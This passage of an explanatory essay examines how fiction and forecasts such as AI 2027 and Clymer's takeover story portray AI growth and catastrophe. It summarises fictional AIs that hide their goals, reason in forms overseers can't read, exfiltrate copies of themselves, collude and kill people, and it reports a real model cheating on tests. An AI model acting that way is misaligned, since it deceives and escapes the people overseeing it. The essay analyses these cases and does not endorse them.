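Suppose a 120-minute film covers 60 months at an even rate, so each minute covers half a month of story. The machine's ability doubles every four months, or every eight minutes of film. It doubles 15 times and finishes at 32,768 times its starting ability.

At minute 60, halfway through, the AI has 0.55% of its final ability. It reaches 1% and 10% at about minutes 67 and 93, and 50% at minute 112. Its share at any point is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of doublings left (7.5 at the halfway point).

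The most useful unit available for "ability" is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. If the film starts with a machine whose time horizon is 3.5 minutes, the later values are as follows.

| Minute of film | Months of story | Time horizon | Share of final value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 minutes | 0.003% |
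| 24 | 12 | 28 minutes | 0.02% |
| 48 | 24 | 3.7 hours | 0.2% |
| 72 | 36 | 30 hours | 1.6% |
| 96 | 48 | 239 hours | 12.5% |
| 112 | 56 | 956 hours | 50% |
| 120 | 60 | about 1,900 hours | 100% |

The last figure is close to a working year. In the column of percentages, almost nothing happens for an hour, but the column of tasks shows that by minute 48 the machine can already do a morning's work on its own, which is remarkable. A film that follows the tasks therefore has something to show in its first half, so a faithful slow build-up need not lose the audience.

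The percentages also depend on where the writer ends the film, because they measure growth against the last frame. If the film ended at minute 60, half of all the growth so far would have come after minute 52. An exponential curve has no bend at which it "takes off", and from any point on it, the curve looks gentle behind and steep ahead. So the formula does not by itself support the part of the LessWrong proposal in which the world ends only in the last few minutes, and something else in the plot has to produce that timing.

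The formula does help with stories about prevention, such as the ones Suzy Shepherd now wants to make. If the characters in this film lengthen the machine's doubling time from four months to eight, its time horizon after five years is under 11 hours instead of 1,900. Audiences will probably miss how much this achieves. When Schonger and Sele asked students how many infections a similar slowdown would avoid, the median answer among those who saw growth rates was 8,600, and the correct answer was about 986,000. Among students who saw doubling times and were asked how much time the slowdown would gain, the median answer was 50 days, which was correct. The film's heroes should therefore say that they have gained five years, the extra time the slower machine would need to reach 1,900 hours.

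### The measured curve

The starting value of 3.5 minutes is the real figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It comes from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The same table lists 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. That is about 206 times the GPT-4 figure, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months, which is one doubling about every four and a half months. The figure in the invented film doubles slightly faster and passes that of Claude Opus 4.6 just after the film's first hour.

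In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high. METR also says that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It could estimate only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. The film reaches 16 hours at about minute 65, so the writer is extrapolating beyond METR's measurements for nearly the whole second half.

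Extrapolation is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January table gives 89 days for the trend since 2024 and about 196 days for the trend since 2019. If the film uses 196 days, its final time horizon is about 37 hours, so the machine can do a person's week of work. If it uses 89 days, the final time horizon is nearly 88,000 hours, which is a person's whole career.

### When every doubling gets its own scene

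In the worked example, each doubling takes eight minutes of film. A writer could give each doubling one scene and make all the scenes about equally eventful. The machine might book a flight in one, fix a website in another, and later run a laboratory. Growth then looks steady, even though the last doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones combined.

A graph with a *logarithmic scale* shows exponential growth as a straight line, because each mark on the axis is a fixed multiple of the one below. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones, though less on a logarithmic scale. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, found that participants underestimated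 growth most on ordinary scales and late in an epidemic's growth, and that their predictions were more accurate on logarithmic scales.

The staircase of equal-length scenes may teach viewers to predict the next step while hiding how large it is. Someone who leaves the cinema thinking "it gets better by about the same amount each time" has underestimated the danger. A writer could compensate by keeping the scenes the same length while making the consequences grow, from one traveller affected in the flight scene to everyone downwind in the laboratory scene.

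The staircase becomes misleading if the doublings speed up, as they would in an intelligence explosion. Suppose that each of the 15 doublings takes 10% less time than the one before and that together they still take 60 months. The first takes seven and a half months and the last less than two. In a two-hour film that moves through the calendar at an even rate, the first doubling lasts 15 minutes and the last about three and a half, so the audience can feel the pace change. If each doubling gets its own eight-minute scene, the pacing no longer shows the acceleration.

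### What actual stories do

The simplest device is a spoken line. The famous example is Skynet's "geometric rate" in *Terminator 2*, which includes no number, so viewers learn only that something is growing quickly. Judging by the experiments, a doubling time would improve the line, and having a character count out the steps would improve it further. This is hard to do without a lecture, and the LessWrong proposal specifically rejects a scene in which a professor, played by Leonardo DiCaprio, explains theory at a blackboard.

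In Luc Besson's *Lucy* (2014), a woman absorbs an experimental drug and becomes superhuman. Numbers fill the screen to show what percentage of her brain she can now use, climbing to 100%. The premise is a myth, since people use all of their brains, but the counter is effective because it shows viewers how far the story has come and makes them wait for 100%, which they know must mean something.

A percentage counter that climbs in roughly even steps gives a nearly backwards picture of exponential growth, because each step is smaller relative to the total so far. Going from 20% to 40% is a doubling, and so is going from 50% to 100%, but going from 90% to 99% adds only a tenth. If the film in the worked example had a counter that showed exponential growth accurately, the display would stay below 1% for the first 67 minutes and go from 10% to 100% in the last 27. A percentage also needs a known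 maximum, and nobody knows what 100% would be for a machine. A counter that showed the time horizon would avoid both problems, because viewers already know how long an hour, a week and a year of work are.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through an intelligence explosion, and the narrator periodically reports the solar system's total computing power. Early in the book, the narrator compares the processing power of the babies born that day with that of the microchips made that day, and predicts that machines will soon account for most of the new processing power. The narrator then looks ahead to when the solar system will have a million instructions per second of computing power for every gram of its matter. In later chapters, machines take planets apart to build more computers.

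Stross's choice of unit, computing power per gram, is clever because it ties an abstract quantity to a supply of matter that can run out, though it means little to most readers at first. By the time planets are disappearing, the reader is watching a shrinking series, which Timmers and Wagenaar found people understand better than a growing one. The method suits a novel, where the narrator can stop the plot for a page and a confused reader can go back. Even in a novel, though, some readers will skim these passages to get back to the family, because they contain no characters.

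A film could try something similar with people. If human work is the only thing limiting a project's speed, the project goes twice as fast each time the humans' share of the work halves. An office with 64 people at their desks, then 32, then 16, would show the growth without a number on the screen, though viewers might well think the film was about layoffs.

Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) marks its sections with lengths of time instead of dates. A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook starts an automated experiment. The program it produces learns to identify with Clippy, the paperclip assistant from old versions of Microsoft Office, and escapes. The first sudden jump in its ability appears on a chart at three in the morning, when nobody is looking.

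Headings that give a span of time can lengthen or shorten as the story goes on. If they lengthen, from a second to a minute, an hour and a day, each section covers 24 or 60 times as much story time as the one before. The reader gets a close view of the early moments, when a fast machine does things no human could notice, and then sees the results arrive all at once. If the headings shorten, from years to months to days, events seem to crowd together, which fits growth whose doubling time is falling. One reader of the LessWrong proposal sketched an opening of the second kind, in which a narrator starts with the invention of farming, jumps to a printed warning about machines in 1863, and slows down as the dates approach a living room in 2022 where somebody hears about ChatGPT.

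Neither order shows how fast AI will improve. When each heading covers a longer period than the last, even a process that grew at a constant rate would look explosive in the final section, because that section covers so much more time. Written scenarios can avoid this problem by printing a chart with labelled axes, as *AI 2027* does, though readers can misread charts too.

### Where the formula stops helping

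A quantity that doubles steadily for years may still level off. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the processes people describe as exponential have some limit, so an S-shaped *logistic* curve may be the better model in the long run. Its formula is N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d)), where K is the ceiling. Some psychologists think people underestimate exponential growth partly because most of the fast growth they have seen did eventually slow down, so it is reasonable for them to expect the same again.

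A ceiling on a machine's ability can be very hard to detect early on. If the film sets one at 1,024 times the starting ability, which is a time horizon of about 60 hours, the machine with the ceiling is only 3% behind the machine without one at minute 40. At minute 60 it is about 15% behind, which is less than METR's correction took off some of its recent figures. By the end, one machine can do a working year's work, while the other has been stuck at about a week and a half for some time. The two versions of the film could have identical first acts, and a character who predicted catastrophe would have the same evidence in both. A careful script might let a sceptic point this out and still turn out to be wrong, without making the sceptic stupid.

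Even if the curve keeps rising, it measures test results rather than harm. A convincing scam email that takes a person a few minutes to write can do harm, while a year's work on a tax database may hurt nobody. The time horizon also describes tasks that the machine fails half the time. A plot that needed ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Those odds are reassuring only if somebody notices the first failure, because a machine that can retry unnoticed is much more likely to succeed. How much damage it does depends on what people have connected it to and whether anyone is watching, and the doubling time doesn't measure either.

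The formula also doesn't specify where the catastrophe begins. The lily riddle has an answer because the pond has an edge, but nobody knows what the equivalent for AI would be, or whether there is only one. In the film, if the machine can take over at 1% of its final ability, the turning point comes at minute 67, which leaves plenty of time for a war. At 10% it comes at minute 93, and at 50% it comes with eight minutes left.

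Exponential growth makes some of this uncertainty less important. A writer who misjudges the required ability by a factor of two misplaces the turning point by four months of story, or eight minutes of film. But no such event has ever happened, so the error could easily be much larger. If the estimate could be off by a factor of a thousand, the turning point could fall anywhere within about 80 minutes, or two-thirds of the film.

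## Setting the story in the near future

No formula gives the date of the catastrophe, so the writer has to choose one. *Terminator 2* came out in 1991 and set its war in 1997. Recent fiction by people who work on AI usually starts even closer to the present, in the month it is published. These writers hope that readers will find it harder to dismiss a world they recognise, but readers may recognise everything in the setting and still not believe the plot.

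### What makes a story seem realistic

Media researchers use the term *perceived realism* for the extent to which an audience thinks a story could happen or resembles the world they know. Because it describes the audience's judgement, an absurd story can score higher than an accurate one.

Alice Hall (2003), in *Reading Realism*, asked groups of young adults what they meant when they called something on a screen realistic. Their answers included plausibility (whether the events could happen), typicality (whether they resemble what happens to ordinary people) and consistency (whether the story explains itself and doesn't break its own rules). Cho, Shen and Wilson (2014), in *Perceived Realism*, later measured these judgements with separate sets of questions and found that they were distinct.

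Films about AI can also be realistic in one way and unrealistic in another. *Terminator 2* is implausible because of the time travel, though its plot mostly makes sense to anyone who accepts that. *Colossus* is consistent almost to the end, but handing over a nuclear arsenal is far from most viewers' experience. *Her* shows many familiar experiences, such as checking a phone too often, but it also includes a machine that no longer needs matter to run on.

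A near-future setting mainly makes a story more like ordinary life, as *The Day After* did by dropping its bombs on Kansas. It does much less to make the last act plausible. It also makes mistakes more damaging. *Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) argues that audiences go along with a story, without constantly checking whether it is realistic, until something clashes with what they know or with what the story has told them. Nobody knows how a starship's computer ought to behave, but hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot and will notice if the one in the film behaves wrongly.

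### Starting with products that barely work

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* suggests a way to make a drone swarm that kills a city believable to an audience. Governments and companies first use swarms for dull jobs, which the public dislikes but tolerates. Then someone connects the swarms to the internet and runs them on the latest AI model. By then the viewer has accepted everything except the last step, which, according to the post, anyone could follow.

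One reader of the post expected later news to remind people of such a film. If it did, each real product would also remind them of what happened next in the story.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, opens in the middle of that year with an entry headed "Stumbling Agents". Companies advertise AI assistants that can order a burrito, but the assistants bungle tasks and few people use them. That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and the product also struggled to find users.

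This prediction was accurate, but the early steps of such a story are easy to get right because they are close to the present. When AI Futures Project graded a passage about how companies train chatbots to follow written rules, it noted that the passage had already been true when published. A reader who has seen the burrito prediction come true may then give more credit to the prediction of a bioweapon five years later. That is reasonable only to the extent that the same reasoning produced both predictions, and according to AI Futures Project, it mostly didn't. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast largely extrapolates straight-line trends. After that, it depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is much harder to predict.

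### How *AI 2027* works

According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI because he was concerned that the company was acting recklessly. In 2021 he had written a shorter story about the years up to 2026. He got many things wrong, but he predicted restrictions on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the new scenario the "promised sequel". Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more readable.

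AI 2027 was written one period at a time, each based on what would follow from the last. Once the scenario reached an ending, its writers discarded it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 readers.

The result reads like a diary of world events, with five entries for the first year and a half and one for every month from January 2027. In the story, a leading American company called OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, each of which helps build the next. China steals Agent-2. By September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October someone leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*.

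The entries in *AI 2027* get closer together as AI gets faster, so the reader feels the acceleration. *AI 2027* also quantifies it with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with its AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for all the time research takes, including the wait for experiments to finish.

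| Entry | What has changed | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with much of the coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Each researcher manages a team of AI copies | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers no longer contribute much | 10 |
| August 2027 | The White House takes superintelligence seriously | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research | 50 |

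The multiplier takes about a year to double at first, but only about six weeks by the summer of 2027. At a multiplier of 50, a year's worth of progress takes about a week.

The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which the authors say account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast. A high multiplier also doesn't last indefinitely. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, a multiplier of 100 gets the machines to the same point in 18 to 37 days.

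The multiplier also allows for bottlenecks, so Lee's complaint about Hollywood plots applies less easily to *AI 2027* than to most stories. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person. This labour only quadruples the rate of progress, because someone still has to decide what to try and the experiments still take time to run.

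A panel beside the story shows forecasts that change as the reader scrolls, and other charts compare the computing power behind real and invented models or show China moving its chips to one site. The charts make the story look based on measurements, and some of it is. But one of the most important graphs, which showed how quickly time horizons would grow, was wrong because its curve did not represent what the authors' own model typically produced. The authors replaced the graph in December 2025, about eight months after publication.

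### Two endings

In *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives must decide in October 2027 whether to slow down AI development, with China only two months behind. The scenario gives an ending for each choice.

Lifland summarised both in AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast on risks from AI. If the committee keeps racing, the misaligned systems design successors that share their goals instead of their makers'. The government comes to rely on them, and in 2028 robots start building more robots. People still formally approve decisions, but the machines run everything. America and China then make a deal to end the arms race. Under the deal, new chips will run only an AI that serves both countries' systems. The deal looks like a diplomatic success, but both countries' systems are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. It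 waited until then because it was in no hurry and wanted to be sure it could survive without people.

If the committee slows down, OpenBrain uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. The new systems turn out to be aligned, though nobody could be confident of that beforehand. This version also includes a deal with China, but here only China's AI is misaligned.

The authors thought the race ending more likely and wrote it first. Lifland gave several reasons for adding a second ending, including that a single one might have made them look more certain than they were. They also wanted to know what success would require. For some time they tried to write a version in which humanity had years to solve the problem instead of a couple of months, but they couldn't find realistic international politics that would allow it. Lifland counts this as something they learned. The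 difficulty is fairly weak evidence against such a future, because a future can be hard to write without being unlikely.

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* site in the first few weeks, as the team reported in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and 166,000 watched an interview about it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

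It is less clear what readers took from *AI 2027*. Its introduction states that the scenario isn't a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy. A critic on LessWrong, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, replies that people treat it as a recommendation anyway, and that they read it as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. This could easily happen, because the theft of Agent-2 is an exciting spy story with an identifiable villain, while the misalignment happens inside the model's weights.

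### A nightmare with the same opening

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, had published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* on LessWrong two months earlier, in February 2025. The story opens that same month. A company called OpenEye has released U2, a model that can use a computer. It is handy for filling in forms but gets confused during long tasks, and software engineers post about its failures. A more capable successor, U3, eventually takes over the world.

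Clymer tells readers at the start that the story is "not a prediction". He doesn't expect AI to progress as fast or be as hard to control as it is in the story. He calls it his worst nightmare, chosen from the futures he finds devastating and disturbingly plausible.

Clymer was therefore describing one of the worst outcomes he could take seriously, while Kokotajlo's team was trying to say what would probably happen. Yet the two stories open in much the same way, with a clumsy assistant in an office in 2025. Readers can learn which kind of story they are reading only from the introduction, which a film wouldn't have.

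### How detail misleads

Every detail a writer adds to a forecast makes it less likely to come true in full, because one more thing could turn out otherwise. Yet people often judge a more detailed description to be more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of students chose the second option. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

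Some critics think the Linda question is partly a trick of language, because people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Another of the experiments avoids this problem and is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate a probability. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and gave an average answer of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and gave an average of 0.47%. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody could compare them. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine, so the forecasters rated the longer story as more than three times as likely.

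Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People expected the result they had been told to picture, he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Sherman and colleagues (1985) found a limit to this effect when they asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

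If this carries over to stories about AI, the familiar early scenes should make the future seem more likely than it is, while scenes with a superintelligence that nobody can picture might make it seem less likely. An abstract argument about AI is hard to picture throughout, so a reader who finds *AI 2027* more convincing than the argument may be offsetting an underestimate with an overestimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned against treating stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). People who bring up *The Matrix* or *The Terminator* when discussing AI tend to treat the film as an example of something that happened, though its writers made it up for reasons unrelated to how likely it was. Yudkowsky thinks even a careful author can't avoid this problem, because a storyteller has to choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster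 can put 30% on it and 70% on the others. His point also applies to *AI 2027*, whose two endings reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones did. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing to object to, since each is likely. But the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even at 90% per step, it is only about 35%.

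Lifland doesn't dispute any of this. He said on the AXRP podcast that many of the specifics were unlikely, and that the team included them on purpose because vague claims are safer but give people less to argue with. In the story, the AI comes to want things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence, for their own sake. Lifland put the probability of those goals at perhaps 10 or 20%.

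He noticed that choosing the likeliest event at every point doesn't work either. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. A story in which nothing strange happens is therefore unlikely, even though each month in it goes the likeliest way. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few strange events, but critics would have objected to each one the team added.

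### Many paths to one ending

The usual reply to the arithmetic is that a detailed story can get most of its details wrong and still be right about the outcome. A forecaster can expect a drunk driver to crash without knowing which lamp post he will hit. If AI could take over in six mutually exclusive ways, each with an 11% chance, the total chance of a takeover would be 66%.

Lifland calls the outcome of the race ending "overdetermined". He thinks people have lost once everyone relies on misaligned systems that run the economy and the army. The biological weapon is only one way the systems could then kill them, and a reader who finds it silly can substitute another.

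This is a fair answer for some of the steps. The ending doesn't depend on the burrito or the leak to the *New York Times*, but other steps matter much more. In March 2027 OpenBrain gives Agent-3 a way of thinking that no longer has to pass through written words, so its makers can't read its reasoning. *AI 2027* suggests substitutes that would have much the same effect, such as an artificial language that only AI systems understand. But it adds that if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". A reader judging how likely the ending is can concentrate on steps like this one and ignore the incidental details.

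The reply that there are many paths to catastrophe also needs more support than it usually gets. Nobody has written most of these paths down, and each would have its own uncertain steps. A single mistaken assumption, for instance about how training shapes an AI's goals, could rule out most of them at once.

### Checking the dates

A prediction that AI will one day be dangerous can't be proven wrong, because it has no deadline. *AI 2027* was meant to be checkable, and it invited critics to publish forecasts of their own. One such forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary would have happened. The second claim already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

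*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's check of its own forecasts for 2025. The team compared the pace of real events with the story's for each measurable prediction and found that, overall, the world had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. They judged most of the descriptions that can't be measured to be on pace.

The individual predictions varied widely around this average. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the authors put the real gap at no more than two months.

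Progress on coding time horizons was 0.66 times the predicted pace using the faulty graph, or 1.04 times using the corrected one. It is a little uncomfortable that correcting a graph can change a forecast from a clear miss to a near-perfect hit. The authors explained the mistake and published both figures.

Other methods give a higher total than 0.65. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would have counted too heavily. That choice went against their own interest, though they were still grading their own work. One reader asked how they could grade OpenBrain's lead without saying which real company was OpenBrain, and doubted that any single company was ahead. The invented name avoids offending real companies, but it makes part of the forecast hard to test.

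The multiplier matters most to the plot and is also the hardest thing to check. The story puts it at 1.9 by the end of 2026. A trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a survey at Anthropic in April 2026, staff thought AI made them about four times as fast at coding. These results come from different tools and different people, and the second is the staff's own estimate. Neither measures research as a whole, of which coding is only one part. The authors say the real multiplier is behind the story's, partly because they now think AI was giving less help in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote it.

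In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90%. The team had dropped some predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the new figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. The team thought its entry for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next entry, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research into a single effort and builds a giant data centre beside a nuclear power plant. The team thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened.

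So far, *AI 2027* has predicted the actions of engineers better than those of governments. That is a problem for its ending, which depends on a vote by a government committee and a treaty between two great powers. The story's intelligence explosion doesn't happen until 2027, so none of these grades tests the part that people argue about.

### What happened to 2027

At 75% of the story's pace, AI that can replace human programmers would arrive in the middle of 2027 instead of March. At the earlier figure of 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which lasts a year in the story, would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At either pace, the year in the title is probably a little too early.

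The authors partly knew this when they published. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past estimates of the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024, and 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Lifland's was then 2031. They still thought 2027 was the most likely year, which is consistent with these later estimates because the probability can be highest in 2027 and then decline slowly over decades, leaving most of it after 2027.

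Most newspapers missed the distinction. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's even-odds date had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to 2035. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The authors complained that several articles had compared the old most likely year with a new even-odds date, which made the change look bigger than it was. Their complaint is fair, but they put one year in the title of *AI 2027* and all the qualifications elsewhere, so 2027 is the date readers are likely to remember.

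The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved one of his forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the date by which he sees a 50% chance that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland made a similar change. Both shortened their timelines slightly more in the second-quarter update.

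They could have changed the story to match before publishing it, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a great deal of work. Each entry depends on the ones before it, so a new date for the superhuman coder means new figures for chips, money and Chinese spies in every later month. Linking the steps carefully makes a story convincing, but it also makes the story very hard to revise.

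### Writers overtaken by events

Novelists have had this trouble for longer. William Gibson was writing *Agency* (2020), about an AI named Eunice in the San Francisco of 2017, when Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Gibson has said that the present he had been describing no longer existed. He turned the book into an alternate history in which Trump lost. In 2013, Charles Stross announced that he would not write the third novel in the series that began with *Halting State* (2007), because almost everything he had invented for the first one had already happened.

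The world went somewhere Gibson hadn't expected, while Stross ​was right about where it was going, but it got there too soon. Stross's problem is worse for a film meant as a warning. If the film takes three years to make and its machine does something alarming in the first act, audiences may already have seen a real machine do it, and the scene will seem dated instead of unsettling.

Real events began to catch up with *AI 2027* before it was published. In one passage, an AI learns to please its supervisors while ignoring what they want. Before publication, the authors added a note that something similar might already be happening, because OpenAI had caught one of its models cheating on tests after the model wrote "let's hack" in its notes to itself. In the entry for February 2027, OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed soon after publication,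 in June 2025.

A website can be updated to deal with such things. The text now includes dated notes, including one from November 2025 explaining that its authors don't know when AGI will arrive. A filmmaker can't add notes once the film is in cinemas. Leaving the year off the screen and keeping the news out of the background would help, though the film would lose some of the familiarity that was the reason for setting it in the present.

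## Fictional stand-ins for real companies and leaders

A story set this close to the present needs someone to build the AI, and audiences already know the most likely candidates by name. *AI 2027* mentions the real *New York Times* and US AI Safety Institute but invents its leading AI company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain is a *stand-in*, an invented company or person that audiences can recognise as a real one. Most fiction about AI catastrophe uses stand-ins, though Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial*, due in cinemas in December 2026, names OpenAI and its chief executive.

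### How audiences recognise them

The name is the quickest way to identify the real company or person behind a fictional one. OpenBrain combines OpenAI with Google Brain, formerly one of Google's research groups, and its Chinese rival DeepCent combines DeepSeek with Tencent. OpenEye, the company in Joshua Clymer's takeover story, sounds like OpenAI. "Nole Tusk", from the LessWrong proposal for a blockbuster, is Elon Musk with the first name reversed and one letter of the surname changed. Names like these take no screen time to explain, but they sound like jokes, which won't help a film meant to leave its audience frightened.

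Most viewers of *Ex Machina* will recognise Google in the fictional company BlueBook because its search engine handles nearly all the world's searches. The company's name comes from a set of notes by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, which few viewers will know, rather than from a pun on Google. Its founder, Nathan, has noticed that searches record how people think as well as what they want, and he uses them to build the mind of a robot, Ava. He teaches her facial expressions by secretly switching on the cameras and microphones in people's phones. He says the phone makers know but can't accuse him without admitting that they do the same.

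Nathan's company is a stand-in for Google, but he isn't much like either of Google's founders. He is a type of founder that viewers know from many companies. He lives on a vast, remote estate, drinks until he passes out, and boxes to work off the hangover. He wants his young employee Caleb to treat him as a friend, then makes him sign a strict non-disclosure agreement.

*Mountainhead*, an HBO film released in May 2025, relies on how its characters talk. It was written and directed by Jesse Armstrong, who created the television series *Succession*. Four rich friends spend a weekend in a mountain house while violence spreads around the world. One of them, Venis Parish, has given users of his social network, Traam, tools for making convincing fake videos, and people are killing each other over events that never happened. Venis suggests Musk because he is the richest man in the world, and Mark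 Zuckerberg because he owns a giant social network. Randall, an older investor who cites philosophers to justify what he already wants, may remind viewers of Peter Thiel. The friends discuss the killings in the language of start-ups, in a tone familiar from technology podcasts, and wonder whether to take over a few failing countries.

A stand-in also needs believable rivals. In *Mountainhead*, Jeff Abredazi's company has an AI that can tell real videos from fake ones. Venis wants to buy it because he might otherwise have to withdraw his own tools. When Jeff resists, the other three convince themselves that murdering him would be best for humanity, then try to kill him and fail. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has DeepCent close behind it and several American companies not much further back. Without these rivals, OpenBrain could slow down without losing its lead, and it would no longer resemble any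 real AI company.

Galvanic, the AI company in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the least recognisable of the four stand-ins. It has no colourful founder, and its name doesn't suggest a real company. The book argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and its middle part illustrates this with a story about Galvanic's new model, Sable. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on an enormous number of chips to see whether it can solve famous problems in mathematics. Sable does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read, and during the night it works out that it wants things its makers don't and that it had better hide this. It later gets copies of itself out of Galvanic's control. An engineered disease leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and eventually everyone dies. Readers may still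 recognise Galvanic's procedure, with its huge overnight run and safety checks that seemed good enough.

### Why invent a name?

Galvanic's blandness suits the book because the "anyone" in the title is part of the argument. Readers who took Galvanic for OpenAI could conclude that a more careful company would have done better, which is the hope Yudkowsky and Soares most want to discourage. *AI 2027* gives a similar reason for OpenBrain, which represents whichever company is ahead so that no existing one is singled out. Even so, plenty of readers will have taken it for OpenAI because its name begins with "Open".

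An invented company also lets the writer invent events. At the end of *Ex Machina*, robots stab their maker Nathan, the founder of BlueBook, to death, and Ava escapes, leaving Caleb locked in. This would be grotesque with a real founder, and viewers would spend the film comparing the actor with the man. Real companies also change while a film is in production. Facebook's parent company became Meta in 2021, and Twitter became X in 2023. Because BlueBook is fictional, its name and its position as the world's most popular search engine won't go out of date.

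The best-known reason for using fictional stand-ins is fear of a defamation suit, which people can bring over false statements that damage their reputation. Three well-known cases suggest that changing a name protects writers less than they might expect.

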